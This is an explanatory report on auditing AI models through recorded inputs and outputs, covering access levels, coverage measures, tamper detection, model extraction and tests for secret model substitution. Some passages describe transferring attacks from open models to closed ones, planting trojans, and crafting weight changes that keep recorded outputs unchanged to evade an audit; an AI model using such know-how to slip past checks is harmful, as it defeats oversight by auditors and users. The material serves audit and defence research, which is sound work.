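# Auditing an AI model from recorded inputs and outputs, compared with inspecting its internals

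## What is an audit by recorded inputs and outputs?

An audit of an AI model is an examination of how the model behaves, or of whether a claim about it is true, usually by someone other than the company that built it. Outside auditors mostly send the model inputs, record its outputs, and use these records to infer what the model is like. Another method is to read the numbers inside the model while it runs. This is part of interpretability, a field that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Unless the model's files are public, auditors need the developer's permission to read these numbers, and developers seldom give it. It therefore matters a good deal how much auditors can learn from inputs and outputs alone.

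An audit by recorded inputs and outputs examines recorded pairs, each consisting of one input and the model's output, along with the settings under which the model ran. Following an input through a model by hand helps show what such a pair can be evidence of.

### One input through a small network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which then determine what the model computes.

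This example uses a toy network with two inputs, two units in the middle, one output and six weights. The first unit multiplies the first input by 2 and the second input by −1, then adds the results. The second unit does the same with −1 and 1. Each unit then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is 2 times the first unit's value plus 5 times the second's.

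If the input is the pair (2, 1), the first unit computes 2×2 − 1×1 = 3, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The second computes −1×2 + 1×1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output is 2×3 + 5×0 = 6. The 3 and the 0 are activations, the intermediate values that a network computes while it processes one input. A different input would give different activations, but the six weights would stay the same.

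A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one number in the calculation changes slightly. Raising the first weight from 2 to 2.01 raises the output from 6 to 6.04, so the gradient for that weight, at this input, is 4. The gradient for the weight of 5 is zero because that weight multiplies the second unit's output, which is zero. Changing the weight to 50 would leave the output at 6. Gradients with respect to the inputs show how to adjust an input to raise or lower the output.

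A large language model does a similar calculation with billions of weights, often using smoother variants of the ReLU. Its last step gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

Recorded pairs are evidence about the weights because the input affects the output only through them. For example, the pair (2, 1) → 6 rules out every set of weights that would have turned (2, 1) into 7. But the evidence is indirect. The auditor sees the 6 but not the activations or weights that produced it, and many other sets of weights would also give 6. Some weights may also have no influence on a recorded output, as with the weight of 5 here. Parameter coverage measures how much of the model the recorded inputs test, as the share of weights for which a small change would alter the output on at least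 one of those inputs.

### What the record has to hold

For the toy network it is enough to write down (2, 1) and 6. For a commercial language model it is not, because other things besides the weights and the user's text shape the reply. The provider usually puts a system prompt in front of the user's text, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see. There are also sampling settings, chiefly the temperature, which governs how freely the software departs from the most probable token (at zero it always takes the top one). A pair that is to count as evidence needs at least:

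- the exact input, character for character, with any earlier turns of the conversation
- the system prompt, or a note that the auditor could not see it
- the model version, the date, and the provider or software that ran the model
- the sampling settings, including the random seed if there is one
- the complete output
- the probabilities of the output tokens, where the provider reveals them

The model version is hard to record reliably. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may put new weights behind an old product name without telling anyone. OpenAI offers a "system fingerprint" field to help users track such changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators also encounter overloaded providers swapping in weaker or quantized models (quantized models store their weights with less precision to save memory), and updates during an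 evaluation that invalidate the earlier results. An auditor who records only the product name may end up with input-output pairs from two models in one file and no way to sort them.

If the record leaves out the system prompt or the settings, an auditor can mistake a change in either for a change of model. *CertClaim* (2026), a paper on checking which model a paid service uses, points out that several existing tests compare the service with the claimed model in a single reference configuration. An honest provider who has only rewritten the system prompt can then appear to have swapped the model.

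Output probabilities are worth recording because the text can vary even when the model hasn't changed. At temperature zero, a model doesn't always give the same reply to the same prompt. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if one adds from the left, and to 1,010 if one adds the two 4s first. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on an analysis from Thinking Machines Lab, traces much of the variation to batching. The server processes several users' prompts together, and the size of the batch affects how it adds, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers on two occasions. These tiny differences can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, and the rest of the reply may then change too. An auditor who has the probabilities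 can see that there was a near-tie, whereas harmless rounding and a changed model can look much the same in the text alone. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies variation in the token probabilities themselves for a similar reason, since they shift whether or not the text changes.

Most published records fall well short of the list. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 200,000 evaluation results in 31 formats. Counting each format equally, 23% of the rows gave the temperature and 27% gave the platform that served the model. Counting every row equally, the platform was missing or unknown in 98%. Most of these results are scores taken from papers and leaderboards, so audit files may be more complete. The team also reran three models on fourteen public benchmarks and compared the results item by item. One benchmark had drawn different test examples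 under the same recipe. On another, one model family's official replies were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced text. Where the serving details were missing, the team could see that two records disagreed but could not always say why. Their format marks an unknown setting as unknown instead of filling in a default, which seems a good habit for auditors too.

### Levels of access

What an auditor can record depends on what the developer lets her access. The usual terms for this access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to AI and argues for wider access.

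| Access | What the auditor has | Something it newly allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, nothing else | Running a set of test questions and reading the replies |
| Grey-box | Also some internal information, such as output probabilities | Seeing how close the model came to a different reply |
| White-box | Also the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain the model | Calculating which change to an input would move the output most |
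| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Tracing a behaviour back to the data that taught it |

The first three kinds of access are nested, each including the one before it. Outside-the-box access is independent of them, since an auditor can have the training data but no way to query the model, or the reverse. A recorded input-output pair that includes output probabilities is, strictly speaking, a grey-box record.

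Writers disagree about what counts as black-box, grey-box or white-box access. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (retraining a model on one's own data) as white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, calls it grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues call it outside-the-box access. Charnock and colleagues class the reasoning text that some models write before they answer as black-box material, while Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean having the deployment logs and system prompts but none of the model's internals. Readers therefore learn little from the statement "we had grey-box access" unless the auditor lists what she could see and change.

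How much deeper access helps depends on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, treated access as a scale running from the output, through the raw score behind it, to the hidden layers. In one experiment they trained 1,650 small classifiers and had an automated auditor estimate each one's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. Seeing the internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, whereas going from 4 queries to 100 cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's own model was large enough to use the extra queries. This is roughly what one would expect, because the fairness gap is calculated from outputs alone.

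The second experiment simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input, and tested whether the auditor could tell. With only yes-or-no predictions, the auditor scored about 0.50, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06, and the first hidden layer 0.05. These are toy classifiers with five input numbers, and their outputs carry far less information than a paragraph of text does. Still, the result shows that anyone using a record of this kind has to assume that the stored output is the model's answer to the stored input.

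### Is it the same model, and what does it do?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that a useful audit requires at least black-box access, because this access yields concrete evidence about the specific system being examined and shows how it would behave in practice. That is right as long as the system in use is the one the auditor tested. Whether they are the same system is a separate question from what the model does, though people often conflate the two.

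An identity audit checks whether a deployed model is the same model that somebody examined or that the provider advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) deals with providers that bill for one model and secretly serve a cheaper one. A property audit checks whether a model behaves in a particular way, such as treating two groups differently or giving dangerous instructions when prompted in a certain way. The fairness experiment above is a small property audit.

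Suppose an auditor examines a coding assistant in March and stores 500 prompts with the replies and the token probabilities. In June she sends the same prompts to the public service under the same settings. The provider could be running only the March model or a cheaper one, which gives plainly different probabilities on most of the prompts. The June probabilities match the March ones on every prompt, apart from small rounding differences, so the provider is running the March model. But she can't tell from this record whether the assistant plants a security flaw in its code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company, because none of the 500 prompts mentions that company. The match shows only that if the assistant does this in June, it did so in March as well.

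Before an identity audit, the auditor must also decide what counts as the same. A quantized copy has slightly different weights but may behave almost identically; *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* treats undisclosed quantization as a form of substitution. A new system prompt may change behaviour a great deal without changing the weights. An auditor vouching for the weights would judge these two cases differently from one vouching for the whole service.

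The hard part of a property audit is choosing which inputs to send, and white-box access can help with this. In the toy network, an auditor who can read the weights sees that the weight of 5 affects the output only when the second input is larger than the first, so she tries (1, 3) and gets 10. An auditor without the weights who happened to send only inputs with the larger number first would never observe that weight's effect, however many pairs she collected.

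Nobody can read the weights of a large model this way, but gradients can guide the search for an input that brings out a given behaviour. The test then needs only black-box access, since the auditor just sends the input and stores the output. Casper and colleagues describe attackers working the same way, often building an input on a model whose internals they can see and then trying it on one whose internals they cannot. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of the time, came from open models in this way. An input-output pair found like this is as good evidence as any other, and anyone who can query the same model under the same settings can check it. The pair does not show whether an auditor with only black-box access would have thought of the input.

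## What does a recorded pair show about the weights?

In the toy network, the pair (2, 1) → 6 is no evidence about the weight of 5, because the gradient for that weight is zero there. Luo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs*, turned this observation into a criterion. An input exercises a weight if the gradient of the output with respect to that weight is not zero. (Gradient attribution, a way of estimating which parts of a network contributed to an output, uses similar gradients for a different purpose.)

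When a vendor sells a trained network as a sealed component, the buyer can't read the weights to check whether anyone tampered with them on the way. The vendor can send a short list of inputs and correct outputs, encrypted so that nobody can alter it, and the buyer can run the inputs and compare the results with the list. This identity audit by recorded pairs can only catch changes to weights that the inputs exercise.

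### Parameter coverage

For a network that computes a function F, the coverage of one input x is the share of weights that x exercises:

coverage(x) = (number of weights θ for which ∂F(x)/∂θ ≠ 0) ÷ (total number of weights)

For a set X of n inputs, let P₁ be the set of weights that the first input exercises, P₂ the set for the second, and so on. Then:

coverage(X) = (number of weights in P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ) ÷ (total number of weights)

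Each weight counts once toward coverage, no matter how many inputs exercise it. In the toy network, the input (2, 1) exercises three of the six weights, so its coverage is 50%. The input (1, 3) exercises the other three, so the two inputs together have 100% coverage.

Every test costs the buyer something, so the vendor wants high coverage from few inputs. Luo and colleagues tried two ways of choosing them. The first is a greedy selection from the training data:

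1. Start with an empty list.
2. For every training image, count the weights it would exercise that nothing on the list exercises yet.
3. Add the image with the highest count, and repeat until the list is full.

The second method makes new images. Training normally holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

1. Start with one blank image for each category that the network recognises.
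2. Take the part of the network made up of the weights that are still unexercised, and measure how far its answer for each image is from that image's category.
3. Use the gradient with respect to the pixels to adjust each image so that this gap shrinks, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Add the finished batch to the list and start again.

Both methods need white-box access, which the vendor has.

Luo and colleagues tried this on a small classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten categories. A randomly picked training image exercised 36% of the weights on average, and an image of random noise exercised 12%. With greedy selection, 10 images covered about 78% of the weights and 20 covered 82%, but going from 20 images to 10,000 added only 4 percentage points. The whole training set left about 8% of the weights unexercised. Luo and colleagues suggest that these weights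 are used for inputs unlike anything in the training data. That would make them interesting to an auditor, but test questions that resemble the training data give no evidence about them.

The generated images covered fewer weights at the start (66% with 10 images) but eventually reached almost 100%. A combined method begins with greedy selection and switches to generated images once one adds more coverage than the next training image would. With 30 images, it covered 92% of the weights, compared with 84% for greedy selection alone and 76% for generated images alone.

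This measure is harder to apply to a large language model, because the smooth functions in most language models seldom produce gradients of exactly zero, as ReLUs do. Nearly every weight would count as exercised by nearly every prompt, even if changing it moved the output by less than the rounding differences between two runs. Exceptions include models that send each token through only a few of their blocks and leave the rest idle. Luo and colleagues had the same problem with a second network, which used a smooth function called tanh, so they required the gradient to exceed a small threshold. The coverage figure then depends on the threshold, so an auditor should report both. She can improve her chances of noticing a small change to the weights by recording the token probabilities and by using sensitive samples, which are inputs built so that such changes move the output a lot.

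### Covering neurons does not cover the weights between them

An older measure, neuron coverage, counts units (called neurons in this field) instead of weights. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *DeepXplore* as the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. They adapted it from code coverage, which is the share of a program that software tests have run. Code coverage was little use for neural networks because, in most of the systems they tried, a single random input ran 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

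Neuron coverage can reach 100% while some weights remain unexercised. Suppose one test activates neuron A but not neuron B in the next layer, and another activates B but not A. Together, the tests cover both neurons. But the gradient for the weight connecting them is A's activation times a factor that is zero whenever B is off, so it is zero on both tests. Somebody could change that weight without altering either output, and only an input that activates both neurons would reveal the change.

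To find out how much this matters, Luo and colleagues altered their CIFAR-10 network 10,000 times in each of three ways and counted how often the tests detected the change. The single-bias attack makes a large change to one bias, a number that a neuron adds to its weighted sum before applying the ReLU. The gradient-descent attack makes small changes to many weights at once. The third adds random noise.

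| Alteration | 10 tests, chosen by neuron coverage | 10 tests, chosen by parameter coverage | 50 tests, chosen by neuron coverage | 50 tests, chosen by parameter coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-bias attack | 42.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% | 95.7% |
| Gradient-descent attack | 53.1% | 82.1% | 90.7% | 97.3% |
| Random noise | 40.3% | 79.6% | 82.6% | 95.2% |

The detection rate stayed close to the coverage. Thirty tests chosen by the combined method exercised 92% of the weights and caught 92.2% of single-bias attacks. The advantage over neuron coverage is large, but the weights between neurons that neuron coverage misses may not explain all of it. A bias has an effect more or less whenever its neuron is on, so covering the neurons should cover most of the biases. Perhaps the ten tests chosen by neuron coverage had not yet reached all the neurons.

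### Does neuron coverage measure the quality of a test?

Pei and colleagues looked for errors rather than tampering. Their program, DeepXplore, searched for inputs that both raised neuron coverage and made several similar networks disagree, because when networks disagree, at least one must be wrong. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One self-driving network correctly steered left when shown a photograph of a road, but steered right, into the guardrail, when shown a slightly darker copy.

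Other researchers soon doubted that coverage had much to do with this success. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the success probably came from the search itself, which targeted inputs that fool networks, and that such inputs can be found wherever one looks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100%, and adds that faulty behaviour in unusual cases can still turn up after that. High neuron coverage therefore does little to distinguish a good test from a bad one.

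Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues ran the largest check in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They built 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, using two standard methods for making images that fool a network. They added a term to these methods that rewarded higher neuron coverage, and varied its strength. They then tested whether sets with higher coverage found more defects, measured by how often the images fooled the network. Of 64 correlations, one for each combination of network, method and threshold, only 2 were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

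One could object that the added term competes with the goal of fooling the model, so pushing hard for one will reduce the other. Average success did fall from 65% without the term to 35% at its greatest strength. The experiment is therefore a fair test of coverage as a goal for generating tests, but a less direct test of coverage as a measure of tests made in other ways. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not go as far as calling coverage useless. Their coverage figures also depend heavily on the threshold. On the original images, average coverage was 86% at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75.

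Yan and colleagues got a similar result in a separate experiment the same year. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they retrained networks on test images generated to raise coverage and found that the networks' quality did not rise with coverage.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) give the main constructive reply in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. They accept that the old measure works badly and blame its on/off threshold, since a neuron below the threshold can still affect the output. Their replacement, NLC, measures how widely the activations in each layer spread across the test inputs and how they vary together. They report that NLC correlates with both the diversity of a test set and its ability to reveal errors.

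Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, object that NLC isn't a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron the activations +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes the original tests. Yuan and colleagues had ignored any test that lowers the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. They also found that the last layer alone contributed over 89% of the total. Their more basic objection is that coverage is different from the ability to find faults, since a few tests aimed at known weak points may find many faults while covering little.

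Nearly all of this work used image networks. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested old and new criteria, including NLC, on five language models built on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Inputs that made the models err raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise did. The criteria were better at recognising a varied test set, since coverage rose with the variety of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and with the number of categories represented in 30. An auditor could therefore use neuron coverage to notice that her 500 prompts are too similar, but high coverage would be weak evidence that the prompts had found the model's faults.

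The evidence on neuron coverage doesn't apply directly to parameter coverage. Luo and colleagues used parameter coverage to detect changed weights, and there is an obvious reason why it should work for that purpose. They did not test whether inputs with high parameter coverage are better at finding bad behaviour, and the evidence on neuron coverage is a reason not to assume they are.

### Full coverage and coordinated changes

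Even for detecting changed weights, 100% coverage leaves a gap, which a network with six weights is enough to show. It computes

f(x) = v1·relu(w1·x) + v2·relu(w2·x)

with w1 = (1, 0), w2 = (0, 1) and v1 = v2 = 1. In other words, it adds its two inputs, counting negative ones as zero. Suppose an auditor has recorded two pairs, (2, −1) → 2 and (−1, 2) → 2. The gradients are:

| Input | w1, first | w1, second | w2, first | w2, second | v1 | v2 |
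|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Every column has a nonzero entry, so coverage is 100%, and a small change to any one weight will alter a recorded output. Increasing the first number in w1 from 1 to 1.25 raises the output for (2, −1) from 2 to 2.5. Increasing the second from 0 to 0.5 lowers that output from 2 to 1.5.

The two changes cancel out on the first input. With w1 = (1.25, 0.5), the first unit computes 2×1.25 − 1×0.5 = 2, as before. On the second input it computes −1×1.25 + 2×0.5 = −0.25, which the ReLU turns into 0, so that output also stays at 2. The auditor sees both outputs match the record, even though f(1, 1) has gone from 2 to 2.75.

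A third recorded pair, (1, 1) → 2, would expose this change but not every change. Also setting w2 to (−0.5, 0.75) makes all three recorded outputs match again, but changes f(1, 2) from 3 to 3.25. Each pair gives one equation about the weights, and coverage checks only that every weight appears in at least one equation. Ruling out all small combined changes takes as many independent equations as there are weights that can vary. If v1 and v2 are fixed, four weights can vary here, and adding (1, 2) → 3 as a fourth pair is enough. A model with billions of weights would need billions of equations, although one long reply with its token probabilities gives many.

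Changes to the weights seldom cancel like this by accident, and the detection rates for random noise support this. The gradient-descent attack also altered many weights, but it wasn't designed to evade the tests. Someone who knows the recorded inputs could look for weight changes that keep the outputs for those inputs the same, so an auditor has good reason to keep the inputs secret.

### Different weights, same function

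Some changes to the weights would not show up in any number of pairs. For example, doubling w1 to (2, 0) and halving v1 to 0.5 doubles the first unit's activation, but the smaller output weight cancels the increase, so f is the same for every possible input.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists several ways to alter a fully connected network without changing its outputs. One can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number c and its outgoing weights by 1/c. One can also reorder the neurons in a layer, merge two neurons that have identical weights, or delete a neuron whose output the next layer multiplies by zero. Reordering alone gives a layer of 512 neurons more than 10^1,000 equivalent arrangements.

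So even a complete record of every input and output could show only that two models compute the same function, not that their weights are the same. This doesn't matter to an auditor who cares only about behaviour. Someone comparing activations would see that the first unit's activation on (2, −1) is now 4 instead of 2, and would have to work out that this doesn't change the output.

### How much of the weights can pairs recover?

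Input-output pairs can reveal nearly everything about the weights of a small ReLU network, apart from the symmetries. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated the problem as a kind of code-breaking. They recovered a digit-recognition network with 100,000 weights from about 3 million queries in under an hour, and their copy agreed with the original to within 0.00000003 on all inputs. That is about 30 queries per weight, with inputs chosen for the purpose, so an auditor's file of ordinary test questions is much weaker evidence about the weights. The method also relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear, meaning their graphs consist of flat pieces joined at sharp edges.

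Later methods need less computing or less informative outputs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* describes a method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, but it can fail on neurons that almost never switch between on and off. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes a method that needs only the predicted label. It was tested on tiny networks, with 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons, and recovered every neuron except those that never or hardly ever switch on. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The exceptions matter to an auditor because a neuron that switches on only for some rare input could be the one that produces a hidden behaviour.

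Researchers have recovered much less from commercial language models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) targeted the last layer, which turns the model's internal vector into a score for every possible token. For under $20, they recovered this whole layer, up to symmetries, from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, confirming that the internal vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers respectively. For gpt-3.5-turbo, a much more widely used model at the time, they recovered the exact size of the vector and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000 in queries.

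Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, asked why nobody had extracted weights beyond the last layer, and concluded that the outputs do not contain the necessary information. Khilar's toy model has a layer with 2,048 incoming weights: 32 neurons, each reading a vector of 64 numbers. Those vectors vary in only 8 of the 64 possible directions. The weights can therefore change along 32×56 = 1,792 dimensions, or 87.5% of the total, without affecting any output. When Khilar made substantial changes along these dimensions, the outputs stayed identical to within rounding error.

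Parameter coverage would not reveal this. Unless the 8 directions line up with individual numbers in the vector, each of the 2,048 weights has a non-zero gradient on some input, so the layer's coverage is 100%. The free changes require adjusting several weights together, as in the network with six weights.

They are harmless in Khilar's model because no input can reach the other 56 directions. In a real audit, the recorded inputs might cover only a few directions, and inputs the auditor never sent might reach others, as (1, 1) did above. Khilar's result is for a toy model, and the note does not establish how much of a real language model's weights cannot be recovered for the same reason.

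## Can recorded pairs show that a deployed model is still the one that was audited?

In the coding assistant example, the auditor recorded a trusted model's outputs, later sent the same inputs to the deployed model, and compared the two sets of outputs. If an unchanged model always gives the same output to the same input, any difference shows that something has changed. A full match is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a change to the weights may not affect the outputs for those inputs.

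Careful tampering often leaves ordinary outputs unchanged. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, considered a customer who uploads a network to a cloud company and can then only send inputs to the running copy and see its outputs. In one test, they retrained a traffic-sign network to misread stop signs but still read the other signs correctly. Checking two ordinary test images exposed the change in only 10.6% of trials, presumably because few test images showed a stop sign.

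### Sensitive samples

The customer does better with sensitive samples. Suppose somebody changes the weights W by a small amount Δw. Each output then changes by roughly its gradient with respect to the weights, times Δw. The customer doesn't know Δw, so she looks for an input x at which these gradients are large overall. He and colleagues measure this as

S(x) = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ(W, x)/∂W‖²

where fᵢ is the network's i-th output. In other words, one takes the gradient of every output with respect to every weight, squares them all and adds them up.

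In the toy network from the start of this report, the input (2, 1) gives nonzero gradients of 4, 2 and 3, so S = 16 + 4 + 9 = 29. The input (1, 3) gives 5, 15 and 2, so S = 254, and the same small change to the weights will usually show up much more clearly there. Larger inputs also raise S without testing anything new: doubling (2, 1) to (4, 2) takes S from 29 to 116. The search therefore needs limits. For images it runs like this:

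1. Start with an ordinary photograph.
2. Calculate S, and the gradient of S with respect to each pixel.
3. Adjust the pixels slightly in the direction that raises S, and cut off any value outside the valid range of 0 to 255.
4. Repeat until the image differs from the original by more than a set limit, or for at most 1,000 rounds.

A single sample exercises only some of the weights, so He and colleagues made 100 samples and picked a few greedily, each time adding the one that activated the most new neurons. Ten samples chosen this way activated 3,296 of the 4,096 neurons they considered in a face-recognition network. Counting neurons instead of weights makes little difference here, because He and colleagues built their samples to be sensitive only to the last layer, where each weight connects a neuron directly to an output.

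They then tested four kinds of change. The first was a trojan, which causes a network to make mistakes only on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a particular pair of glasses. The second and third made the traffic-sign network misread stop signs. The fourth compressed an image classifier by storing its weights in 8 bits instead of 32. The figures below are detection rates when the customer sees only the network's first-choice label.

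| Change to the network | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan in face recognition | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 97.9% | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
| Compression to 8 bits | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% | 99.1% |

Fewer than ten queries were enough to pass 99% in every case. When the network returned its top three labels instead of one, a single sample caught every change. These results are strong, but the setting is narrow. He and colleagues chose the last layer because all the attacks they knew of altered it. Their experiments don't show how well the samples would detect a change confined to earlier layers. The method also can't distinguish tampering from a legitimate update, so the customer has to make new samples whenever she updates the model.

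A sensitive sample looks much like an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Both are ordinary inputs with a change that people hardly notice. An adversarial example gets a different answer from the original input when the weights are the same, whereas a sensitive sample z gets a different answer when the weights change from W to W + Δw, so f(W, z) ≠ f(W + Δw, z). The original model need not make any mistake on z. Attackers can sometimes build adversarial examples with black-box access, but building a sensitive sample takes white-box access to the trusted copy. Anyone can then use the sample through black-box access.

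Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, found that tests more sensitive than ordinary inputs are also easier for a dishonest provider to recognise.

### Fingerprinting with ordinary inputs

Ordinary inputs can still identify a model if the auditor chooses them well. Model fingerprinting identifies a model by comparing its outputs with those of known models. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) did this in *FBI* with unmodified photographs and 1,081 image classifiers, which included 35 publicly available networks and many modified versions of them.

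They first recorded how every known network labels every photograph. To identify an unknown network, they sent it the photograph they expected to rule out the most candidates, discarded the networks whose recorded label didn't match the reply, and repeated this with the rest. For example, if 60 of 100 candidates label a photograph "husky" and 40 label it "wolf", one reply removes at least 40 of them. Many networks could be identified with fewer than three queries.

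This works because even good classifiers make mistakes, and their mistakes differ. It assumes that the unknown network is on the list of known networks. If it isn't, Maho and colleagues measure how closely its labels track those of each known network and assign it to the nearest family.

A company looking for stolen copies of its model wants that tolerance, since a thief may compress or retrain the copy. An auditor usually wants a test that detects such changes. If the provider has retrained the model since the audit, a "same family" result is reassuring but doesn't reveal the change.

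### Why are language models harder?

The tests so far rely on a network that gives the same output every time it receives the same input, which is why He et al. report no false alarms. Language models normally sample their tokens, so two different replies to the same prompt are not evidence that the model has changed. The auditor has to test whether two sets of replies could plausibly come from the same probability distribution.

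This is a statistical test whose null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the provider is honest. The false-alarm rate is how often the test flags an honest provider, and its power is how often it flags a dishonest one.

Providers can also run the same model honestly in many ways. They choose the temperature, cut-offs that exclude unlikely tokens, penalties for repeating words, default system prompts, hardware and numerical precision, often without documenting them, and each choice can change the replies. The null hypothesis therefore has to be composite, meaning it covers every legitimate deployment. This avoids flagging an honest provider who has only rewritten the system prompt, but it makes small substitutions harder to detect.

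The usual formulation of this problem is model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2024. Their test collects several replies to each prompt from the provider and from a reference copy of the model, and counts the character positions at which pairs of replies differ. It then checks whether replies from the two sources differ more than replies from a single source do. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that this test had already flagged public services that deviated from the open weights they claimed to run.

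### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues wanted a test that needs only one reply per prompt and uses prompts like those ordinary users send. The test's main idea is that a reply from the claimed model should look like a random pick from that model's replies. The auditor needs her own copy of the claimed model and proceeds as follows.

1. She sends each prompt once to the provider and generates many replies to it with her own copy. Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts, with 100 reference replies for each.
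2. She scores every reply. For each token, she finds its place in her copy's list of possible next tokens, with the most probable first. The score is the average logarithm of these places. A reply whose three tokens came 1st, 1st and 4th scores (0 + 0 + 1.39) ÷ 3 = 0.46.
3. She ranks the provider's reply among the reference replies, as the share that score lower plus a random fraction of any ties. Suppose five reference replies score 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.46 and 0.80. Three are below 0.46 and one ties with it. If the random fraction is 0.5, the rank is (3 + 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.70.
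4. She does this for all n prompts and sorts the ranks from lowest to highest, as r₁ to rₙ. If the two models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1.
5. She measures how far they depart from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

With four prompts, perfectly even ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.10, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.85 are close to these and give ω² = 0.03. Ranks of 0.70, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give ω² = 0.66. An honest provider's ω² would exceed roughly 0.45 only 5% of the time, so the auditor would reject the second set. Those ranks are all high, which means the provider's replies keep containing tokens that the claimed model rates as unlikely.

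To measure power, Zhu and colleagues sent a share of the queries to a substitute model, varied this share from none to all, and averaged the power over that range. When the substitute was a 4-bit copy of the claimed model, their test averaged 0.39 for Gemma, 0.64 for Llama and 0.59 for Mistral, all small open models. The test of Gao and colleagues averaged 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50. With 8-bit copies, neither test exceeded 0.16. A hidden system prompt designed to remove the model's safeguards was much easier to detect, with averages between 0.86 and 0.90. An auditor worried about tampering may find this acceptable, since changes that alter behaviour more are easier to detect, but she can't rely on these tests to detect mild quantization.

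The test also flagged real services. Llama replies from two providers, Nebius and Novita, failed in 96% and 99% of trials, compared with 9% for a local copy on different hardware. The replies differed from the reference, but an unusual setting could explain this as well as a different model could. Even a small formatting difference can trigger the test of Gao and colleagues. It flagged Mistral replies from Hugging Face in every trial, which Zhu and colleagues traced to a missing space at the start of each reply. Restoring the space lowered the rate to 21%. The test of Zhu and colleagues, which scores tokens instead of comparing characters, flagged this service in only 19% of trials before the space was restored.

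### Allowing for honest differences

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the composite null directly. It tests for partial substitution, in which the provider answers most requests with the advertised model and the rest with a cheaper one. The settings an honest provider might use tend to shift all the replies together, whereas partial substitution adds individual replies that look out of place. The method removes the shared shift and then counts the replies that still look out of place.

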